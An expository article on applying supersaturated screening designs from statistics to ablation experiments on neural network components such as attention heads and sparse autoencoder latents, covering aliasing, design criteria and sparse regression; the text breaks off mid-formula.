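# Supersaturated designs for testing which internal features of a neural network affect its outputs

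## Features, ablations and factorial experiments

A supersaturated design is an experimental plan with too few runs to estimate the effect of every factor separately. Statisticians use such plans for screening, the early stage of an investigation, when there are many possible causes, most of which probably have little or no effect, and each run takes time or money. *Design of Experiments for Screening* (Woods and Lewis, 2015) reviews the methods, which began with physical experiments and later spread to numerical models, where a run is one execution of a computer program. A neural network is also a computer program, with a very large number of internal parts. Researchers can test which parts affect a given output by switching some of them off and observing the change, but there are soon more parts than runs they can carry out.

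It is an open question whether supersaturated designs would help there. No published study appears to have applied a design under that name to the inside of a network, so the use of these designs on networks is an analogy still being tested, not an established method. The closest work is *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which removes random sets of attention heads and names its method after compressed sensing, a related idea from signal processing.

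### Neurons, attention heads and latents

Most language models are transformers, which turn each piece of text into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer in turn adds to that vector, and the final version determines the next word. The running total is called the residual stream. Each layer contains several attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and an MLP block, which transforms each position on its own. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) points out that any part can influence any later one, because every part adds its output to the same stream.

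In the broad sense used here, a feature is any internal unit that an experimenter can intervene on. Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, calls this a "component". The smallest common example is a neuron, a single number inside an MLP block that varies with the input. An attention head is much larger. It computes a weighted sum of vectors from other positions and adds the resulting vector to the residual stream.

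Unlike neurons and attention heads, the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) are not part of the network's architecture. Researchers turned to them because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) report in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that attention heads have the same problem. One explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more properties of the input than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks can do this by giving each property its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. The overlap does little harm as long as few of the properties are present at once.

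An SAE is a small second network that researchers train to undo this packing. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) gives the usual form of its first half, the encoder. For an activation vector x, the encoder computes

c = ReLU(Mx + b),

where M is a learned matrix, b a learned vector, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The list c is much longer than x, and training pushes most of its entries to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the original vector as a weighted sum of learned directions, x ≈ c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + …, usually with a constant added. Each entry cᵢ is a latent and dᵢ is its direction. The rebuilt vector is only approximately right, so an experimenter who wants the network to behave normally before any removal has to add the missing remainder back.

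Elhage and colleagues use "feature" for a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve in an image, but concede that the term is hard to define satisfactorily. Sharkey and colleagues note that many researchers call the entries of an SAE "latents" because "feature" has several meanings. A latent may not match a property that the network uses, but an experiment can still test it as long as the experimenter can switch it off.

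### Removing a feature and measuring the output

Ablating a feature means removing its contribution while the network runs. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, lists the usual replacements for the missing value: zero, an average over many inputs, or the value the feature took on another input. The choice affects what the result means. The experimenter overwrites one number to ablate a neuron and a whole output vector to ablate a head. To set a latent to zero, the experimenter subtracts only cᵢdᵢ from the activation vector.

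The network then runs with the altered values, and the experimenter records one number, such as the gap between the scores of two candidate words or the share of benchmark questions the network gets right. Li and Subramani clamp a set of units to zero and measure accuracy on 200 questions that they did not use to choose the set. In their notation, do(S ← 0), S can be any set. Software can ablate several features at once, and everything that follows depends on this.

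Ablation directly tests whether a feature affects the network's output, but it requires running the network again. It is easier to collect the inputs on which a feature is strongly active and guess its role from them, but Sharkey and colleagues object that this gives only correlational explanations. A feature's activity can closely track a topic without affecting the answer.

### Factors, levels and effects

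In statistics, NIST's *Process Improvement*, a handbook chapter from the US standards agency, describes an experiment as deliberately changing one or more factors to observe the effect on a response. When the experiment is on a network, each factor is one feature with two levels, coded +1 when the feature is in place and −1 when it is removed. A run is one evaluation of the network with a chosen set of features removed, and the response y is the number the run produces.

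The main effect of a factor is the average response over all combinations with that factor at +1, minus the average over all combinations with it at −1. With d factors there are 2ᵈ combinations, and each average covers half of them. The averaging matters because the effect of one factor can depend on the others. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model answers 80 per cent of a set of questions correctly, 78 per cent without head A, 79 per cent without head B, and 40 per cent without both. Removing A lowers the score by 2 points if B is in place and by 39 points if B is already gone, so the main effect of A is the average, 20.5 points. The main effect of B, calculated the same way, is 19.5 points.

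The heads in the example interact, because their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Removing the first head alone loses 2 points and removing the second alone loses 1, but removing both loses 40. Woods and Lewis measure an interaction as half the difference between a factor's effect at one level of its partner and its effect at the other. Removing the first head loses 2 points when the second is present and 39 when it is absent, so the interaction is (2 − 39)/2 = −18.5. Such a pattern is plausible. Erramilli lists backup heads, which can compensate when another head is missing, among the reasons the effect of one part of a transformer depends on the state of others.

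The simplest model of such data leaves interactions out:

y = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b_d x_d + error, with each xⱼ equal to +1 or −1.

Here b₀ is the average response over all combinations. Moving xⱼ from −1 to +1 changes the prediction by 2bⱼ, so the main effect is twice the coefficient. In the two-head example, b₀ is 69.25, and the coefficients are 10.25 for A and 9.75 for B. The model therefore predicts 89.25 per cent for the intact network, where the true score is 80, and 49.25 per cent with both heads ablated, where the true score is 40. Its predictions are off by 9.25 points on all four combinations because it leaves out the interaction between the heads.

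Some studies code a removed feature as 1 and an intact one as 0. This relabeling leaves the model the same, but the coefficient becomes −2bⱼ, the change in score that removal causes, and the constant becomes the predicted score of the intact network.

In a factory experiment, the error term represents scatter between repeated trials. A network with no randomness in its settings gives the same answers every time, so the scatter comes mostly from the choice of questions. For accuracy on 100 questions, the standard error is √(p(1−p)/100), where p is the true accuracy. This is 5 percentage points at an accuracy of 50 per cent and 4 points at 80 per cent. If every run uses the same questions, part of this scatter is common to all runs and cancels when one run is subtracted from another. Erramilli recommends pairing runs in this way. But in his version of the model, the residual also contains the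 network's nonlinear response and any error from a poor choice of units, and, unlike textbook noise, its size depends on which features the experimenter removes.

### One at a time or several at once

Suppose for now that the noise is independent from run to run with variance s², and that effects add up. There are seven features to test, and we can do eight runs.

The obvious plan is to run the intact network once, giving response y₀, and then once with each of the seven features removed individually, giving responses y₁ to y₇. The estimated effect of feature j is y₀ − yⱼ. Each response has variance s², and the variances of independent quantities add even when the quantities are subtracted, so the estimate has variance 2s². All seven estimates also share y₀, so a baseline response that is two points too high raises every estimate by two points.

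The alternative is to remove several features in most runs. In the plan below, + means the feature is kept and − means it is removed.

| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | − | − | − | + | + | + | − |
| 2 | − | − | + | + | − | − | + |
| 3 | − | + | − | − | + | − | + |
| 4 | − | + | + | − | − | + | − |
| 5 | + | − | − | − | − | + | + |
| 6 | + | − | + | − | + | − | − |
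| 7 | + | + | − | + | − | − | − |
| 8 | + | + | + | + | + | + | + |

Woods and Lewis build this array by writing out all eight combinations of three factors and then multiplying the columns together. Each feature is present in four runs and absent in four. Feature 2 is present in two of the four runs that keep feature 1, and in two of the four that lack it, so its contribution cancels when one compares the two groups. Statisticians call the plan orthogonal because this is true of every pair of columns.

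The estimated effect of a feature is now the mean of four responses minus the mean of the other four. If the responses are independent, each mean has variance s²/4, so the difference has variance s²/2, a quarter of the variance of the one-at-a-time estimate for the same number of runs. The variance is lower because every estimate uses all eight runs, whereas each one-at-a-time estimate uses only two. An experimenter removing one feature at a time could reach s²/2 by performing all eight runs four times, for 32 in total. A better split, with six intact runs and three for each removal, still takes 27.

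The advantage of an orthogonal plan over removing features one at a time grows with the number of runs. The variance of an estimated effect is 4s²/N in an orthogonal plan with N runs, while for single removals it stays at 2s² however many features there are. With 1,023 features and 1,024 runs, the variances are s²/256 and 2s².

All this assumes that effects add up. Column 4 of the array is the run-by-run product of columns 1 and 2, so if features 1 and 2 interact, their interaction becomes part of the estimate for feature 4, and the eight responses cannot reveal it. This mixing of two effects in one estimate is called aliasing. Removing features one at a time doesn't solve the problem, because it measures what each feature does while all the others are present. In the two-head example, single removals would show losses of 2 and 1 points but not the collapse to 40.

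*Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) describes the same difficulty in an ablation of four add-ons to a coding agent, which are much larger components than the internal features of a network. The paper argues that if two add-ons help only in combination, removing them one at a time cannot separate their main effects from their interaction. The study ran eight of the sixteen possible combinations, chosen so that no main effect was aliased with an interaction between two factors. Eight runs can do that for four factors but not for seven, because estimating the overall mean and seven main effects uses up all eight runs.

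### The counting problem

The orthogonal plan improves precision but does not reduce the number of runs. The main-effects model has d + 1 unknowns, one coefficient for each feature plus b₀, and ordinary least squares needs at least that many runs to give a unique answer. Eight runs is therefore the minimum for seven features under any plan.

Seven is also unrealistically small. The six models that Bair and colleagues studied have between 512 and 1,920 attention heads. For Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 heads, removing each head in turn takes 1,024 runs. If each run tests the model on 100 benchmark questions, that makes about 100,000 answers for one model and one skill. A greedy search, which removes the head whose loss does the most damage and then repeats the process with the rest, needs roughly 5,120 runs to find five heads. *ProxySPEX* (2025), which also estimates interactions, limits the number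 of heads to 96 by studying three layers at a time in the same model family.

Heads are easier to test than neurons or SAE latents because there are far fewer of them. In Gemma-2-2B, a small model, Li and Subramani count 234 heads and MLP blocks together, but 239,616 MLP neurons and 425,984 SAE latents. Larger dictionaries are common. The second release of Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* tools includes SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 3 models. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) lists versions of these SAEs with about 16,000 and 262,000 latents each, and dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B with about 32,000 and 128,000. Using the smaller Llama dictionary at each of the model's 32 layers would give about a million latents to test, a thousand times the number of heads. If a benchmark run took one minute, removing them one at a time would take 17 hours for the heads and two years for the latents.

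Some of that burden is avoidable. On a single short prompt, most latents are already zero, so the experimenter can leave them out because setting them to zero changes nothing. Over a whole benchmark, the experimenter can presumably leave out far fewer. Sharkey and colleagues warn that running one pass through the network for every latent may take too much computation, and they also point to gradient-based approximations that score all the features at once. However, a gradient describes the effect of a very small change, while removing a feature completely is a large change.

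An experimenter who uses only real removals, and can run a few hundred of them, will have far fewer runs than unknowns. Infinitely many sets of coefficients in the main-effects model then fit the data equally well, so choosing among them requires an assumption from outside the data. Screening experiments assume effect sparsity, which means that only a few of the factors have effects that matter. Woods and Lewis call this principle crucial and widely observed. They warn that where it fails, a small screening experiment may not detect the active factors reliably, and a much larger investigation becomes necessary.

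## Why effects are confounded when factors outnumber runs

A two-level design for d factors is supersaturated if it has fewer than d + 1 runs, the number of coefficients in the main-effects model. Woods and Lewis give this as the original definition, and *Sequential Supersaturated Screening Experiments* (Han, Mylona and colleagues, 2026) still uses it. The eight-run plan for seven features has exactly d + 1 runs, so it is not supersaturated, but adding an eighth feature without adding a run would make it so. Some later work also treats interactions as effects of interest. Under that wider definition, the seven-feature plan is supersaturated too, because seven features have 21 pairwise interactions.

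### Changes in the effects that no run reveals

The matrix X has one row per run. Its first column is all 1s, for the constant b₀, and each other column contains the levels of one feature. The main-effects model is then y = Xb + error, where b lists the coefficients.

Now look for a list of numbers v, not all zero, with Xv = 0. This means solving n equations, one per run, in d + 1 unknowns. When the unknowns outnumber the equations such a v always exists, and adding it to the coefficients changes the prediction for none of the runs:

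X(b + v) = Xb + Xv = Xb.

Least squares minimizes the sum of squared differences between the observed and predicted responses. Since b plus any multiple of v gives the same predictions as b, all of these coefficient vectors fit equally well. The textbook formula (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy can't be used because XᵀX has no inverse. *Strategies for Supersaturated Screening*, by Weese, Stallrich and colleagues, states that the estimate is unique only if X has full column rank, meaning that no column is a weighted sum of the others. This is impossible when X has more columns than rows.

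Even if an experimenter scored each run on a million questions and removed almost all the noise, the tie would remain. With 1,024 attention heads and 300 runs, the changes in effects that the runs cannot detect fill a space of at least 725 dimensions. Only runs that remove new combinations of heads can shrink this space, and each one shrinks it by at most one dimension.

The data can still determine any weighted sum of the predictions for the completed runs, because that sum is the same for b and b + v. Each such sum is usually a mixture of effects, and the design determines which mixtures are available.

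### Ten features in six runs

Suppose we can afford six runs and want each feature present in three and absent in three. There are 20 ways to choose three runs out of six. Choosing the opposite three only swaps the pluses and minuses, which leaves ten different columns. Woods and Lewis print a design that contains all ten:

| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
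| 1 | − | − | − | − | − | + | + | + | + | + |
| 2 | − | − | + | + | + | − | − | − | + | + |
| 3 | − | + | − | + | + | − | + | + | − | − |
| 4 | + | − | + | − | + | + | + | − | − | − |
| 5 | + | + | + | − | − | − | − | + | + | − |
| 6 | + | + | − | + | − | + | − | − | − | + |

The inner product of two columns, sᵢⱼ, is the number of runs where they agree minus the number where they differ. For balanced columns, sᵢⱼ/n is their correlation. Features 1 and 2 agree in four runs and differ in two, so their inner product is 2 and their correlation is 1/3. Every other pair has a correlation of 1/3 or −1/3. *A Bit-Parallel Tabu Search Algorithm for Finding E(s^2)-Optimal and Minimax-Optimal Supersaturated Designs* (Morales and Bulutoglu, 2023) gives the inner product of two balanced columns as 4a − n, up to sign, where a is the number of runs in which both factors are at the high level. This is never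 zero when n = 6, so no two balanced columns can be uncorrelated in a six-run design.

Four of the columns are enough to show the confounding. If A, B, C and D are the features in columns 1, 4 and 8 and in column 2 with its signs reversed, the six runs remove each possible pair of these features once. Every run therefore has two of the four features present and two absent, so their levels always add up to zero.

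Suppose the average score is 60 and the coefficients are (1, 1, 0, 0), so that A and B both raise the score and the other two features have no effect. The run without A and B scores 58, the run without C and D scores 62, and the other four score 60. If the coefficients are instead (0, 0, −1, −1), so that A and B have no effect and C and D both lower the score, all six scores are the same. The run without A and B still has both C and D, so it scores 58. The run without C and D scores 62, and the other four each have one of C and D, so they score 60.

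The six runs determine the differences between the effects of A, B, C and D, but not their common level, because adding the same number to all four coefficients does not change the predictions for these runs. One more run, with nothing removed, would fix the level, since the first set of coefficients predicts 62 for the intact network and the second predicts 58. This design is not supersaturated, because it has six runs for only five coefficients. A better choice of runs, such as removing the features one at a time, would have found all four effects.

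One extra run is not enough when all ten features are included. There are eleven coefficients, so six runs leave five dimensions in which the coefficients can change without changing the predicted responses, and a seventh run leaves at least four. Fifteen different sets of four columns cancel in the way just described, once some of their signs are reversed, and each pair of features belongs to two of those sets. If exactly two features are active, with effects of equal size and the wrong combination of signs, two other pairs explain the data equally well. Without noise, unequal effects avoid this exact tie, but real responses are noisy, so effects that are close in size will also be hard to assign to the right features.

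A single active feature is harder to misidentify. Suppose only A matters and its main effect is 12 points. No other single feature or pair of features could produce the same six scores. The simplest alternative is that B, C and D each have an effect of −12 points and A has none. An experimenter who believes that few features matter will choose A, and sparse regression also selects A, but the six scores fit both explanations equally well.

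The confusion also shows up in the simplest possible estimate, the mean score with a feature present minus the mean score without it. In a balanced design, if effects add up, its expected value is

Eᵢ + Σⱼ rᵢⱼEⱼ,

where Eᵢ is the feature's true main effect and the sum runs over all the other features, each weighted by its correlation with feature i. This is aliasing between main effects. If A is the only active feature, with an effect of 12 points, its estimate is right, but every other feature in the table appears to have an effect of 4 points in one direction or the other. For B, C and D the estimate is −4. In the rival world, where those three have true effects of −12, the estimates are again 12, −4, −4 and −4, so the one feature that does nothing comes out on top.

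Real effects can disappear in the same way. If A has an effect of 12 points and B has an effect of 4, the expected estimate for B is 4 − 12/3 = 0. Woods and Lewis call this "cancellation", and use "amalgamation" for when aliasing inflates an estimate.

### Leaving the correlations to chance

The first experiments of this kind did not control the correlations. Satterthwaite (1959) promoted "random balance" designs for use in industry, engineering and research. In these designs, the experimenter draws the runs at random from all possible combinations of levels. The method puts no limit on the number of factors, and in that respect it resembles the random removal of sets of attention heads by Bair and colleagues.

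In *Quick Analysis Methods for Random Balance Screening Experiments*, Anscombe (1959) describes plotting the responses against each factor in turn, picking the factor with the clearest trend, subtracting its effect, and plotting what remains against the other factors. Anscombe expected this method to work best when very few factors matter, and to work fully only when just one does.

He objected that the design itself is a gamble. Random balance may work well on average, but an experimenter has only one design and must ask, "should I trust to one now on this occasion?" Two factors may by chance have identical columns, and then no analysis can determine which of them caused a response. He calculated that the squared correlation between two randomly shuffled columns averages 1/(n − 1). For two-level factors, this is also the average share of one factor's squared effect that reappears as a false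 effect of the other when the experimenter analyzes the factors one at a time.

With six runs, the average squared correlation between two columns is 1/5 under random shuffling, compared with 1/9 in the systematic table. Most of the difference comes from pairs of shuffled columns that are identical or exact opposites, which has a one in ten chance of happening for any given pair. Ten features make 45 pairs, so we should expect four or five pairs whose effects we can't separate.

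Anscombe thought that a systematic design might always be more efficient, but he credited random balance with being easy to write down and with pressing orthodox statisticians to consider screening many factors in few runs. John Tukey was more favorable. In the discussion of Satterthwaite's article, he said it is "perfectly natural and wise to do some supersaturated experiments", a remark that Weese and colleagues quote at the start of their paper.

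### Scoring a design by its correlations

Booth and Cox replaced luck with a computer search in 1962. They wanted the columns to be as close to orthogonal as possible, and scored a balanced design by the average squared inner product over all pairs of factors:

E(s²) = [2/(d(d − 1))] Σ sᵢⱼ², summed over all pairs i < j.

The "E" stands for an average over pairs, not over noise. The table of ten features has E(s²) = 4, because every inner product is 2 or −2.

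A supersaturated design cannot have a perfect score of zero. With n runs, each column is a vector in n-dimensional space, where at most n columns can be mutually perpendicular. The column of 1s is one of them, which leaves at most n − 1 for the features. If there are more than n − 1 features, some must be correlated.

How much they must correlate follows from comparing runs instead of features, the route that *Construction of E(s^2)-optimal supersaturated designs* takes to its lower bounds. For any two runs, count the features at the same level and subtract those at different levels. The squares of these numbers, taken over all ordered pairs of runs and including each run with itself, have the same total as the squares of the inner products between columns. A run compared with itself gives d. In a balanced design its comparisons with the other n − 1 runs must add up to −d, and their squares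 are smallest when they are all equal. Working this through gives

E(s²) ≥ n²(d − n + 1)/((d − 1)(n − 1)).

For n = 6 and d = 10 the bound is 36 × 5/(9 × 5) = 4. The design in the table reaches this bound, so no balanced design of the same size can do better by this measure. Morales and Bulutoglu list sharper bounds for sizes where no balanced design can reach this one.

Dividing by n² turns the bound into an average squared correlation of (d − n + 1)/((d − 1)(n − 1)). Anscombe's figure for random shuffling is 1/(n − 1), so the best conceivable design has an average (d − n + 1)/(d − 1) times as large. This ratio is 5/9 for the small table, 0.71 for 1,024 heads in 300 runs, and 0.9993 for the 425,984 latents in Gemma-2-2B, also in 300 runs. If the average is what matters, careful construction therefore helps moderately for heads and hardly at all for latents.

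The average correlation at this scale is also small. In the best case for 1,024 heads in 300 runs, a typical correlation is about 0.05, so a head with an effect of 12 points would shift the estimate for another head by about 0.6 points. But the largest correlation can be much higher. Anscombe's approximation to the chance distribution implies that it would be a little under 0.3 among the half million or so pairs of randomly shuffled columns. Han and colleagues use the Welch bound to set the scale of unavoidable aliasing. When the number of factors d exceeds the number of runs n, the largest inner product between columns is at least √(n(d − n)/(d − 1)), which here is a correlation of 0.049. There may be no two-level design that reaches this bound, but there is clearly more room to reduce the largest correlation than the average one.

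The minimax criterion, also from Booth and Cox, targets that pair by minimising first the largest inner product and then the number of pairs that share it. Morales and Bulutoglu searched for designs that do well on both scores and found fifteen new ones, such as 27 factors in 16 runs and 29 factors in 18. Those sizes are typical for this literature, but testing a thousand heads would involve far more factors.

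E(s²) applies only to designs in which each factor spends half the runs at each level. Later statisticians dropped that condition and added the column of 1s to the comparison, as column 0:

UE(s²) = [2/(d(d + 1))] Σ sᵢⱼ², summed over all pairs 0 ≤ i < j ≤ d.

The extra terms measure how far each factor is from balance. This matters for networks because an experimenter may prefer to remove far fewer than half the features at once. If a head is absent in only a tenth of the runs, its column is much like the column of 1s, and UE(s²) penalizes the design heavily for this.

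Neither score settles which design is better. *Q_B-Optimal Two-Level Designs* (2025) compares three designs for 14 factors in 12 runs, one optimal under E(s²) and two under UE(s²). The E(s²) design was best only if the experimenter expected fewer than 2.8 active factors. A more basic problem, according to Stallrich, Young and colleagues (2024) in *An Optimal Design Framework for Lasso Sign Recovery*, is that both scores measure the distance to an orthogonal design that cannot exist, and neither is directly connected to the penalised regressions that statisticians now use on the data. They note that in earlier simulations those regressions identified the active factors about equally well whichever of the designs was used.

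### Half of a Plackett-Burman design

Research on supersaturated designs stopped for about 30 years after Booth and Cox. It resumed in 1993, when Lin and Wu independently published ways to build the designs without a search. Both started from Hadamard matrices, which are square arrays of +1s and −1s with orthogonal columns. Removing a constant column from an n × n Hadamard matrix gives a Plackett-Burman design, which tests n − 1 factors in n runs.

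Lin's method halves one of these designs by keeping only the runs in which a chosen column is + and then deleting that column. The 12-run Plackett-Burman design has 11 columns, so this leaves six runs for ten factors. Woods and Lewis obtained the table above this way. In general, a design with n runs for n − 1 factors becomes one with n/2 runs for n − 2 factors.

The remaining columns stay balanced because each was orthogonal to the deleted one, so its pluses and minuses were split evenly between the two halves. Any two of them were also orthogonal over all twelve runs, so their inner products in the two halves must sum to zero. If the inner product is 2 in the half we keep, it is −2 in the half we throw away.

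Halving some orthogonal plans completely confounds two features. In the eight-run plan, column 4 is the product of columns 1 and 2. If we keep only the four runs in which column 4 is +, features 1 and 2 are both present in two runs and both absent in the other two, so we can't separate their effects. The 12-run design avoids this because none of its columns is the product of two others.

Wu's method keeps all the runs and adds columns. Each new factor's column is the product of two existing columns, which is also the column for their interaction. Starting from the same 12-run design, Woods and Lewis add ten such columns to reach 21 factors. Of the 210 pairs of columns, 120 are orthogonal and 90 have a correlation of ±1/3, which gives an E(s²) of about 6.86, the lowest possible. Statisticians are still working out when the method is optimal, and *On the E(s^2)-optimality of two-level supersaturated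 designs constructed using Wu's method* (2025) proves optimality for further families of designs.

Lin tested his method on a 28-run experiment with 24 factors that K. R. Williams had published in the journal *Rubber Age* in 1968. He analysed only 14 of the runs and found essentially the same effects that Williams had found with all 28. Another statistician, Wang, analysed the other 14 runs in the same way and got a quite different list of factors. Later researchers halved the data in other ways and found the same disagreement, which some blamed on correlated columns and others on noise or a lack of sparsity.

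Sundberg (2007), in *A classical dataset from Williams*, found a simpler explanation by plotting the data: the response in run 14 was an extreme outlier. Factor 15 has the dominant effect in the full experiment, but it did not show up in Wang's half, which included run 14. When that run was left out, factor 15 was highly significant. Lin's half happened to exclude run 14, so its result also looked better than it should have.

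The episode is therefore weak evidence either way about aliasing, though for years people used these data as the standard test of new methods. It does show how much a single response can affect the results when there are only 14. The same problem could arise in an ablation experiment if removing one set of features broke the network altogether. That run's extreme score would be genuine, so deleting the run would be harder to justify.

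### A thin record of use

Booth and Cox themselves doubted that the designs would be useful. They had met no practical problem that suited the designs, and thought it "very severe" to require both unimportant interactions and a few dominant effects. Later opinion was divided. Weese and colleagues quote a 2014 review by Georgiou that urges great caution in using the designs at all. They also quote Gilmour, who in 2006 told experimenters to consider the designs seriously if they know nothing about the individual factors in advance but firmly believe that only a few matter. Someone facing a thousand attention heads usually meets the first condition, but whether only a few heads matter is an empirical question.

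Despite hundreds of pages of theory, supersaturated designs have what Weese and colleagues call a "scant record" of practical use. They blame conflicting advice and designs that do not deliver the kind of analysis practitioners expect. They also circulated an informal questionnaire through their own networks and social media, and 13 of the 63 people who replied had used a supersaturated design. The respondents were not a representative sample, and people who answer such a questionnaire have presumably heard of more designs than most, so the true share of users may well be lower. Their worries included low power to detect important effects, the risk of spending a budget and learning little, and doubt about sparsity. Weese and colleagues reply that such an experiment should only ever be the first in a series, with later runs to check whatever it picks out.

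Published examples exist, though some are proposals rather than finished experiments. Morales and Bulutoglu list a study of pesticide residues in water, with 24 factors in 12 runs, and a plan to crash-test a new four-wheel-drive range, with 54 safety features in 28 runs. They also describe a comparison of several supersaturated designs that used data from a computer experiment on 27 factors in a turbine compressor. Woods and Lewis add examples from numerical models of electronic circuits, extraterrestrial atmospheres and maritime terrorism, which are the nearest precedents for a neural network.

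## When a few active factors can be recovered

If only a few factors are active, an experimenter can reject most of the explanations that fit the results of a supersaturated experiment, because they involve too many factors. The direct approach is to search for the smallest set of factors that accounts for the responses, but with 1,024 attention heads there are about nine trillion sets of five to try. Wainwright (2006), in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, points out that this search is NP-hard in general, so a fast method that always succeeds is very unlikely to exist. Statisticians usually solve an easier problem by penalizing the total size of the coefficients instead of the number of nonzero ones, which gives the same answer under certain conditions.

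### The Lasso and the Dantzig selector

The Lasso chooses the coefficients that minimize

(1/2n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ |bⱼ|,

where ŷᵢ is the model's prediction for run i. The first term is the squared error of ordinary least squares. The second is a penalty on every coefficient except the constant b₀, and the experimenter chooses its weight, λ. A coefficient stays at exactly zero unless its column is correlated strongly enough with whatever the other factors leave unexplained. A larger λ therefore tends to give a shorter list of factors.

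In the earlier six-run design for ten features, the levels of features A, B, C and D add up to zero in every run. If only A matters and its coefficient is 6, coefficients of −6 for B, C and D fit the data equally well. The absolute values add up to 6 in the first case and 18 in the second, so the Lasso selects A. If A and B both have a coefficient of 1, coefficients of −1 for C and D fit equally well, and both totals are 2. Coefficients of ½ for A and B and −½ for C and D also fit equally well and have a total of 2, so the Lasso has no unique answer.

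The tie remains even if the coefficients of A and B are 2 and 1. Giving A, C and D the coefficients 1, −1 and −1 fits equally well, and the absolute values again sum to 3. Minimizing this sum can therefore fail to identify A and B even without noise, although a search for the smallest set would find them.

Candes and Tao (2007), in *The Dantzig selector*, proposed a close relative of the Lasso. It minimizes Σ|bⱼ| subject to the condition

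|Σᵢ xᵢⱼ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)| ≤ δ for every factor j.

The Dantzig selector finds the set of coefficients with the smallest total absolute value among those that leave no factor noticeably correlated with the residuals. This is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly even when it is large. The method is named after George Dantzig, a founder of linear programming.

If there is no noise, one can choose the coefficients bⱼ with the smallest Σ|bⱼ| among those that fit the data exactly. This is the classic method of compressed sensing, which reconstructs a signal with few nonzero entries from fewer measurements than unknowns. The mathematics is the same for a supersaturated experiment, where each run acts as a measurement. The main difference is that much of the theory of compressed sensing is about random measurements, while designers of supersaturated experiments usually choose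 their runs deliberately.

### Which factors, which signs and how large

An experimenter may want to know which factors are active, whether each one raises or lowers the response, and by how much. The Lasso can get the first two right and still get every size wrong. With orthogonal columns, it moves each least-squares coefficient toward zero by λ, stopping at zero. If only A is active in the six-run design, with a coefficient of 6, and λ is 1, the Lasso returns 5. The estimated effect of A, which is twice the coefficient, is then 10 points instead of 12.

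The usual remedy is to refit by ordinary least squares, using only the factors that the Lasso selected. This fit has a unique solution if there are few enough factors and their columns are linearly independent. In the example, refitting restores the 12 points. Statisticians call selecting with the Lasso and then refitting the Gauss-Lasso, or the Gauss-Dantzig selector if the first step used the Dantzig selector. Most versions also drop coefficients below some threshold before refitting.

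Refitting works well only if the right factors were selected. If an active factor was left out, the refit attributes part of its effect to the factors correlated with it. Selection also favors factors whose estimates happened to be inflated by noise, and refitting on the same runs keeps that inflation. It is safest to estimate effect sizes from new runs.

A different correction, the debiased Lasso of Javanmard and Montanari, keeps all the factors. It adds to each Lasso coefficient a term computed from the residuals,

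(1/n) Σₗ mⱼₗ Σᵢ xᵢₗ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ),

where the numbers mⱼₗ form an approximate inverse of the matrix of correlations between columns. An exact inverse does not exist when the factors outnumber the runs. The correction allows approximate confidence intervals, but these also depend on sparsity and on having enough runs.

Stallrich and colleagues study sign recovery, in which every active factor gets a coefficient with the right sign and every inactive factor gets zero. This is stricter than finding the active set, though the two become equivalent when the effects are very large. Raising λ reduces the risk of including an inactive factor but increases the risk of missing an active one. They consider a missed factor the worse mistake in a screening experiment, since later runs can rule out false positives but nobody will retest a discarded factor.

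"Active" also needs a definition, because few effects are exactly zero. In *Screening Strategies in the Presence of Interactions*, Draguljić, Dean and colleagues count a factor as active if its coefficient is larger than half the smallest difference in response that subject experts say would matter. For example, if the smallest loss of accuracy that matters is 4 points, a head is active when its coefficient is above 2.

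### Conditions on the design and on the effects

The condition closest to what the Lasso does is the irrepresentable condition. Take an inactive factor and regress its column on the columns of the active factors, which gives a weight wⱼ for each active factor j. The condition is

|Σⱼ wⱼzⱼ| < 1 for every inactive factor,

where zⱼ is +1 or −1 according to the sign of the active effect. It means that the active factors, acting together, must not imitate any inactive factor too well. Wainwright uses a stronger version that covers every combination of signs: the absolute values of the weights must add up to at most 1 − ε, for some positive ε. He remarks that if the basic requirement fails without noise, there is little hope of success with it.

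In the six-run design with A and B active, the weights for C are −½ and −½. If A and B both raise the score, the sum is −1, which is exactly at the limit and is the tie described above. If A raises the score and B lowers it, the sum is zero, and no other feature has a sum above ½ in absolute value. The same six runs can therefore identify the pair in the second case but not in the first, and the experimenter doesn't know beforehand which case applies.

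Nor does the experimenter know which factors are active, so checking the condition in advance means going through every possible active set. The coherence of the design is much easier to compute. It is the largest correlation between any two columns, ignoring sign, and I will write it as c. With k active factors, the absolute weights for an inactive factor can add up to no more than kc/(1 − (k − 1)c). This is below 1 whenever

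k < (1 + 1/c)/2.

The guarantee holds for every active set of that size and every combination of signs, but it covers few active features. For the six-run design, c is 1/3, so k must be below 2 and only one feature can be active. For 1,024 heads in 300 random runs, where the largest correlation is about 0.3, the guarantee covers two active heads. If the largest correlation were as low as the Welch bound of 0.049, it would cover ten. Covering 20 would require c below 1/39, and by the Welch bound that takes at least 613 runs. The guarantee is this weak because it is calculated for the worst case, in which every correlation is as large as the largest one and their effects all add in the same direction.

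The restricted isometry condition of Candes and Tao concerns groups of columns instead of pairs. For a given k, let δₖ be the smallest number for which

(1 − δₖ) Σⱼ aⱼ² ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ (Σⱼ aⱼxᵢⱼ)² ≤ (1 + δₖ) Σⱼ aⱼ²

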